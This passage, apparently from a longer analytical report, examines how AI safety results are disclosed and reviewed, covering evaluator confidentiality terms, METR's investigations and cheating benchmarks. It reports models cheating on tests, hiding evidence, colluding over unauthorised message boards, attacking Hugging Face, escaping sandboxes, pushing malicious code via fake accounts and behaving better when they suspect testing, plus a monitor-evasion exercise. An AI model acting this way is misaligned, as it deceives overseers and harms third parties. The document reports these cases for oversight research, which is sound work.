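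Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which would mean that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's tests. The timing makes that plausible, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a mode that reasons for longer can do better on puzzles without any change to the underlying model. Google's second answer also implies that some newer tests existed, but outsiders could not assess them, which is a problem whichever model was running.

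### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators and averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

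The top companies' grades for sharing information were somewhat better. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, but none of the other six did better than a D+. The reviewers also found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. According to the institute's summary, the published safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision-making authority and truly independent audits.

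The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so a C+ is more a summary of informed opinion than a measurement. One of the ten indicators for sharing information is whether a company took part in the institute's own survey, and none of the ten has a title about how promptly safety reports appear. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before five of the seven releases in the table.

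Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the survey, which let them give input before the grading but not respond to the grades. The institute also records that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties.

### How launch news reaches reporters

News of a model can appear almost as soon as the developer announces it. Fortune published Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) at 1 p.m. Eastern time on the day Fable 5 launched. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) came out the same day, and Axios also covered Fable 5.1 on the day of its release. The timing alone doesn't show whether such coverage came from an embargoed briefing, an exclusive, or a public blog post.

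There is no documented case from these launches of an AI developer forbidding journalists to seek outside comment, as Séralini's team did. It may still happen, since such terms often stay private, as the US Food and Drug Administration's did, and a handful of launches is a small sample. But the comparison between the two practices has to rest mainly on who has access to the evidence and when.

Early access is better documented. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic summarised its alignment results, referred readers to the system card for the full assessment, and included feedback from customers who had tried the model before release. These customers had used the model, which few independent experts had done by the first day. But a company can choose which customers get early access and which of them to quote, so their praise can't replace comment from an expert the reporter chooses. The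 quoted customers resemble the approved list of scientists in the gravitational-wave announcement, except that nothing suggests Anthropic told reporters to speak only to them.

### A claim with the evidence withheld

System cards usually accompany a product, so they can leave out what a company does with models it has not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes this gap and suggests separate regular reports, for example every three months. In December 2026, a striking safety claim was based on unreleased models.

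On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that one of them, the National Security Agency, warned in its own notice of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Neither the companies nor the affected algorithms had been publicly identified.

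The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the Americans.

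On 5 December the two companies identified themselves. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

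Martin's headline shows how easily readers can misunderstand the news when so much is secret. It described the threat as "separate from Anthropic research", meaning a paper Anthropic had published that Monday on the newer standards. That was accurate, but a reader could have concluded that Anthropic had no part in the discovery, when it was one of the two companies behind it.

If the British confirmation counts as review, the review lag is one day from the American announcement. Whether it should count depends on whether the British agency checked the mathematics itself or relied on its partner's account, which the public doesn't know. Its statement is still much stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, because a government cybersecurity agency has little to gain from endorsing a false alarm, while the two companies benefit when people believe their unreleased models are this powerful.

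Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for the rat study, because publishing an attack on working cryptography could help someone harm the public, which Séralini's data could not have done. Even naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look. Researchers can sometimes prove they have broken a cipher without explaining how, by decrypting a message someone else chose. But this would still reveal which cipher is weak, and it works only if the attack is already practical, which may not be true of these weaknesses.

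## Confidentiality and approval terms for outside AI evaluators

Outside evaluators can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access, and developers attach conditions. Evaluators normally sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some also accept an approval right, a contract term that lets the developer review, cut or block what the evaluators publish. METR opens its reports on OpenAI's models with a "note on independence" that describes these terms, and OpenAI has published parts of its contracts. Readers can therefore compare what the terms allow with how the company has used them.

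### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Under one agreement, testers may use their results in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, they reveal no confidential information, and OpenAI first approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes the testers' own work product, outputs from models not yet available to the public, and the terms of the agreement, so a tester would also need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the approval right.

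Another extract, apparently from a differently worded agreement, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers don't need approval to publish results from the public version of a model.

Under these definitions, evaluators have the least freedom over what to say when they publish in time for the first news stories. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reached the general public 13 days after OpenAI announced it, but METR's report appeared on the day of the announcement. If METR's agreement used the same wording, everything METR had seen the model produce was still confidential that day.

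OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR describes a narrower "informal understanding" that the review covers confidential information and intellectual property, but not conclusions about safety. An accuracy check can catch mistakes, but a company that dislikes an evaluator's judgement of a risk can easily present the disagreement as one about facts.

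### Cuts to the 2025 reports

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the public version: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the removals did not affect the conclusions or the tone.

The checklist was a set of questions for OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the answers with making METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR may be right that the missing details would have changed nothing, but readers cannot check this.

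METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was more open on this point. METR printed a summary of each assurance it relied on, so readers can at least see where its judgement depends on OpenAI's word. For example, OpenAI had said that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. In one entry, METR disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions for a forecast.

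The best-documented restriction on outside reviewers concerns gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to test whether a malicious user could push the model past the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons or hacking. OpenAI asked METR and others to review the method, but they could recommend only changes that the company could make within 14 business days.

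METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make it classify a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

The only material edit OpenAI requested concerned the same point. METR's draft had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier version, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR removed the reference and kept the criticism. As METR said, its conclusion did not change, but readers lost evidence about the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met. They cannot tell whether the earlier version was clearer or vaguer about the thresholds.

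### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

For its June 2026 evaluation, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version that apparently lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI supplied instructions for running the model in its coding tool, Codex, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project.

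METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours but left no data for several of the long tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work). METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

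METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion is plausible, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been, because OpenAI supplied part of the evidence.

METR tested Sol's capabilities more than its alignment. To judge alignment, it relied on what it noticed during the tests and on incidents OpenAI reported from its own use of the model. Sol had sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and in some of the incidents it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared this behaviour, because a company that catches clumsy deception would probably also catch something worse.

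Later disclosures weaken that reassurance. In a conference talk that summer, OpenAI said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. It also said that on 26 June, the day METR's report came out, a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store where agents later posted their messages. It is unclear whether OpenAI had noticed any of this by June or had told METR. An evaluator can't assess an incident that the developer has missed or not mentioned, whatever the contract says about publication.

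METR reported that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to OpenAI's review, and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information. OpenAI had legal power over the publication of conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. In this evaluation, those included the remarks on alignment, which drew on incidents inside the company.

### The Frontier Risk Report

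METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered four companies instead of one product. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used those models. METR still needed the companies' approval to release non-public evidence.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

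Some of the evidence could only have come from someone with inside access. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR believes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Current models do their hard thinking in writing that a monitor can read, so METR judged that they would find it very difficult to do the same.

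METR argues that periodic assessments of a company are more promising for this kind of risk than testing each model at launch. Periodic assessments also free the evaluator from the launch-day deadline, but a company that dislikes the first one can decline the next.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI asked them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the agent transcripts available to them grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

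The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills that included many impossible tasks, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, though the investigators found only small trials of these.

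OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. At OpenAI's request, one of these was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was reasonable, and the impossible tasks did matter, but it was also the question most likely to spread the blame. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good. They also could not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

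The investigators had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had six days to read many long transcripts, so they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

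OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated at the top of the public version that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text noted otherwise. The notes identify several cuts. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning directly more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

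OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the text in response. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reports, METR had said that the review did not affect the tone. METR explained in a footnote that it needs good working relationships with companies and did not want to deter them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations influenced its drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its claims and conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, which few evaluators would do, but it means that a developer can soften a report without blocking any of its text.

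### Redactions that readers can see

Anthropic later agreed to terms that addressed undisclosed redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day under the same terms.

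METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Marking the redactions is clearly better than cutting text without notice, because readers know that the published argument is incomplete and roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't check it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

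### Payment and time

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays external testers. METR takes no such payment, but its free use of OpenAI's models during the six days at the company was worth about $400,000.

METR could have afforded to pay this bill itself. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than 170 times the amount of the bill. But it could not have bought the transcripts at any price. The research on drug trials and GM crops sorted studies mainly by who paid for them or employed their authors, and METR is independent by that standard. Anyone counting AI evaluations would also have to record who controlled the evaluators' access.

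Government institutes can also depend on developers. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which is also one of METR's donors, according to METR. A publicly funded institute doesn't need the developer's payment, but it still needs the developer's cooperation if it tests unreleased models by agreement and has no legal power to demand them.

Developers allow outside evaluators anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days. METR's longest visits have been to study monitoring systems. It spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 and, with a Redwood employee, three weeks at OpenAI that autumn. The Hugging Face investigators had six days to examine far more evidence, and had to rely on software they did not fully trust to read much of it.

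### Comparison with the 2012 agreement

Séralini's team and AI developers both gave outsiders early access in return for a promise, but they asked for different promises.

| | Séralini's agreement with journalists | OpenAI's published contract extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Journalists who want the paper early | Testers who want a model or private information |
| What they may not do | Discuss the paper with other scientists before the embargo ends | Reveal confidential information, or publish their findings without written approval |
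| How long it lasts | Until publication, which was a day away when the BBC received its offer | Two years in one extract, and longer for trade secrets |
| Penalty | Refund of the study's cost, "several million euros", if a leak endangered publication | None appears |
| What readers learn | Some of the first news stories mentioned the terms | METR describes them in its reports |

The 2012 terms were harsher in the short run, but they expired within days or weeks. Once the paper was out, reporters could call anyone about it, and nothing in the known terms gave Séralini a say over what they wrote.

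OpenAI's terms let an outside expert examine the model before launch and publish an assessment the same day, which Séralini's agreement was designed to prevent. But OpenAI can remove evidence from that assessment, and some of it may never be published. OpenAI hardly needs a penalty clause, because an evaluator who breaks the agreement can expect to lose access to the next model. The absence of one from the published extracts also proves little, since the full terms may include one and the law already gives companies remedies for breach of contract.

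An evaluator's confidentiality agreement does not bind journalists. A reporter who learns of a launch early may call any expert, unless the developer has imposed a close-hold embargo, which bars reporters from seeking outside comment. But the experts who know the model best have often signed confidentiality agreements, and before publication they can tell the reporter only what the developer has cleared. Other experts are free to talk but haven't seen the private evidence. Even without an embargo, the reporter may therefore struggle to get an informed outside opinion before publication, much as reporters did with the Séralini study in 2012.

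Readers know more about METR's terms than most French readers knew about Séralini's, partly because METR insists on disclosing them. OpenAI's standard wording makes the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator less insistent on disclosure might sign the same terms and never mention them.

### Arguments for and against approval rights

Developers have good reason to keep some information confidential. An evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, or receive a version with its safeguards removed, and either could be valuable to a competitor or a criminal. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It limits the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. METR disclosed in August 2026 that somebody had stolen a key it used for public models, and that attackers had later probed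 its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

This is a good argument for strict security and for letting a developer check a draft for secrets, since an evaluator may not realise which detail would help a rival. It is a weaker argument for letting the developer block a conclusion, because a statement such as "We think the risk is higher than the company does" reveals no training method. A contract could let the company redact specific facts but not the evaluator's overall judgement, which is close to what happened in the October assessment at Anthropic.

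Supporters also argue that the choice is between restricted access and none. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, saying that increased access and better methods made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. METR calls its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and supports trying out such arrangements before formal oversight adds friction. An evaluator who refused all approval terms would mostly be limited to models already open to the public, and would have learned little about the message board.

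The argument holds only while access is voluntary. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation objected that if OpenAI disliked METR and Redwood's report, it could decline to invite them next time or stop providing free use of its models. The company still gets credit for allowing an independent investigation. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who compared the limits to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the scope of a crash investigation, which he said would make the public furious.

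The comparison is fair about scope but a little harsh on OpenAI. The company brought in the investigators within weeks of the attack, while its own inquiry was still under way, and gave them more data when they asked. The report also contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the approval right did not reduce it to advertising. But outsiders cannot compare it with the report METR would have written if it had needed nothing further from OpenAI.

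In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator also asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, and accused it of "taking steps to limit independent accountability". The senator calls their work an "independent audit", but METR has rejected that description for some of its earlier evaluations, and using the term loosely credits a company with more scrutiny than its evaluators claim to have provided.

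Fortune's article called for a regulator that could investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. The regulator's investigators would not depend on a company's goodwill for access, although they would still have to keep some secrets out of their public reports. OpenAI's contracts would not block compelled disclosures, at least under the more permissive extract, which already allows disclosures required by law or court order.

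## Developers' results compared with outside tests of the same models

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it and publish what they find without asking the developer. Anyone can then compare their figure with the developer's. If the two differ, somebody may have exaggerated, but there are also innocent explanations:

- The model may not be the same. Developers test early versions, change models after launch and sell one model with different sets of safeguards.
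- One side may have allowed more computing power, so that the model could reason for longer or make more attempts.
- The prompts and tools may differ. A model that can run code will usually solve more mathematics problems than one that can't.
- The scoring may differ, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did when it counted cheating in different ways.

Few of developers' safety results can be compared with an outside test of the same model, and nobody seems to keep a full list of those that can. Most of the known cases came to light because a journalist or blogger noticed a conflict between the two results, or because the developer invited the outside tester. News coverage favours conflicts, and developers are probably more willing to invite a reviewer when they expect to do well. The known cases can therefore show why results differ, but not how often outside tests confirm developers' figures.

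### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, months before the public could use it. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The next-best model had solved 2% of them, according to Candid.Technology.

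o3's FrontierMath score impressed even the people who had made the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that its author was "really freaked out" and asked Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, about the score the next day. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author later decided that they had read too much into the score. By then a smaller model, o3-mini, had reached 20% when allowed eight tries at each problem, and 32% with a programming tool.

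OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own result of about 10% two days later. This was about four months after OpenAI announced its result, and for nearly all of that time Epoch was waiting for the model's release.

Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used more computing power or better "scaffolding", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. OpenAI might also have used an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. On those sets, OpenAI's score would mean about 45 correct answers and Epoch's about 29. If the sets were equally hard, chance alone would produce such a wide gap between the scores less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

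Harder problems in the newer set can't explain the whole gap either. Even if the newer set contained all 180 of the older problems and o3 solved none of the added ones, its 29 correct answers would be only 16% of the original 180. The remaining possible explanations are differences in computing power, scaffolding or the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model.

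BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Chen had also mentioned the unusual settings. But people remembered the higher score, which customers probably couldn't reproduce with the product they later received.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. It commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

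Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but it did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them until contributors and others raised concerns. Many contributors had not known that the sponsor was an AI company, although Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that much.

OpenAI had the solutions and could have trained o3 to reproduce them. The released model's score of 10% is some evidence against this, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done much better. Epoch AI was free under the contract to test any model and publish the results, and it published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's. OpenAI's funding did not suppress an unwelcome result in this case, but the approval right delayed disclosure of the funding. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's results, now includes a note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to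 part of it.

The dispute does not affect what AI can do in mathematics today. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd.

### Cheating by AI agents

On 1 December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures "reward hacking", or how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished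 without reporting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, cheating in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Anthropic measured something similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections on reward hacking in training, impossible tasks and escapes from a sandbox (a closed test environment) in the company's system card for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. For one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026.

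A third set of figures comes from a blogger at Goodhart Labs, whose team ran its unfinished cheating benchmark on Fable 5.2 when the model came out. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls the findings very tentative.

| Who ran the test | What they counted | Fable or Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Scenarios in which the model used outside files or credentials | 3.1% | 3.3% |
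| Gray Swan | Runs with any cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Goodhart Labs | Runs with cheating, averaged over its benchmark | About 10% | About 30% |

Anthropic's figures are close to Gray Swan's, but this may be a coincidence, because they cover different behaviour in different tasks. Comparing the two models within each test is more informative. Anthropic and Gray Swan found them almost equally likely to misbehave, while Goodhart Labs found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as the other model. Gray Swan's results differ more from Goodhart Labs' than from Anthropic's, so neither outside figure can be treated as the true rate.

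OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with Gray Swan's. In the simulation of internal coding tasks described earlier, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra, and counted warnings of serious misbehaviour. Deleting another team's file might not trigger such a warning.

Even outside testers who all report "cheating" may count different things. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted any action that broke an explicit rule or went beyond the scope of the task. Its automated monitor can miss some of these actions, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of cheating show what its tool detected and are not absolute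 claims about any model.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for the model was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

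These figures can both be correct. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. It counted only scores of 6 or more, which required awareness of the test to be connected to a choice the model made. A model could suspect a test nearly every time and act on the suspicion less than half the time. The test scenarios also differed. Still, a reader who saw only the 43% could easily conclude that the model rarely noticed the other tests.

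cheema also complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One day earlier, peralice had published a rough measurement. The team took a test environment in which models often cheat and added a sentence stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a single environment, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, and ordinary tests don't announce themselves so bluntly.

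If models from other developers also behave well when they suspect a test, the problem extends beyond Anthropic's results. Developers and outside testers could both find low rates of misbehavior, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its case the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it believed.

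Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed about evaluation awareness in October, after studying the same incident. In July, AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

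Both organisations published their analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of the test. Access to the transcripts had established what Mythos 5 did but had not resolved this disagreement.

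Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that in simulated replays for AISI, the model often decided for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

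### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some outside reviewers check a developer's argument instead of repeating its tests. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of any other developer's.

The earliest review, by METR, covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice report on models in use in summer 2025. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed. Its review came out with the report on 28 October 2025, so the review lag was zero.

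METR had read the unredacted report, questioned Anthropic's staff and learned, for instance, how much more computing power the company had used for its newer models. Its questions also helped Anthropic discover misunderstandings among its staff about whether the company's training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. METR's agreement therefore shows that the argument held up under informed criticism, although METR had not confirmed every fact in it.

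Later reviews took about one to three months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the August report on 14 August, the day the report came out and 67 days before METR's first review of it.

That review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence might still support the lower rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They could judge whether the report's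 argument was coherent, but with no other evidence they were unlikely to notice anything Anthropic had left out.

METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data for its review of 5 November, which came 83 days after the report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so newer models were already in use when readers learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold.

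METR had made a related objection in May, that Anthropic's February argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mythos 5.2 came out a few days later, and Anthropic decided that it did not reach the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision, citing METR's estimate.

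Outside assessments can also rely mostly on the developer's own numbers. For its September assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) drew mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, on a questionnaire and on an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR approved for the system card and posted on its own site. Any agreement between METR's conclusion and Anthropic's is therefore weaker evidence than agreement based on a separate set of tests.

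### Reports that nothing happened

A developer may also report that it looked for bad behaviour and found none. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins by Claude models described earlier. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident while preparing material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

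Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. All four came from tests built by one partner company, so Anthropic was in effect reporting that it found no such break-ins outside that company's tests.

The model could hardly have broken into anything without internet access, so it is fairer to count only the 9.2 million transcripts with access as trials, rather than all 481 million. By the rule of three, finding no cases would then put the upper limit at about one break-in per 3 million transcripts, compared with about one per 160 million if all the transcripts were counted.

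This assumes Claude recognises every break-in it reads about. It caught all four known cases, but a reviewer that catches only 47% of cases would catch four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Allowing for a catch rate that low roughly doubles the limit, to one in 1.5 million. Cases that Anthropic had already found may also be easier to recognise than those it hadn't.

The rule also requires independent trials, and these were not independent because the four incidents shared a misconfiguration that connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. Another mistake of that kind could expose thousands of runs at once, even though the average rate in past transcripts was low.

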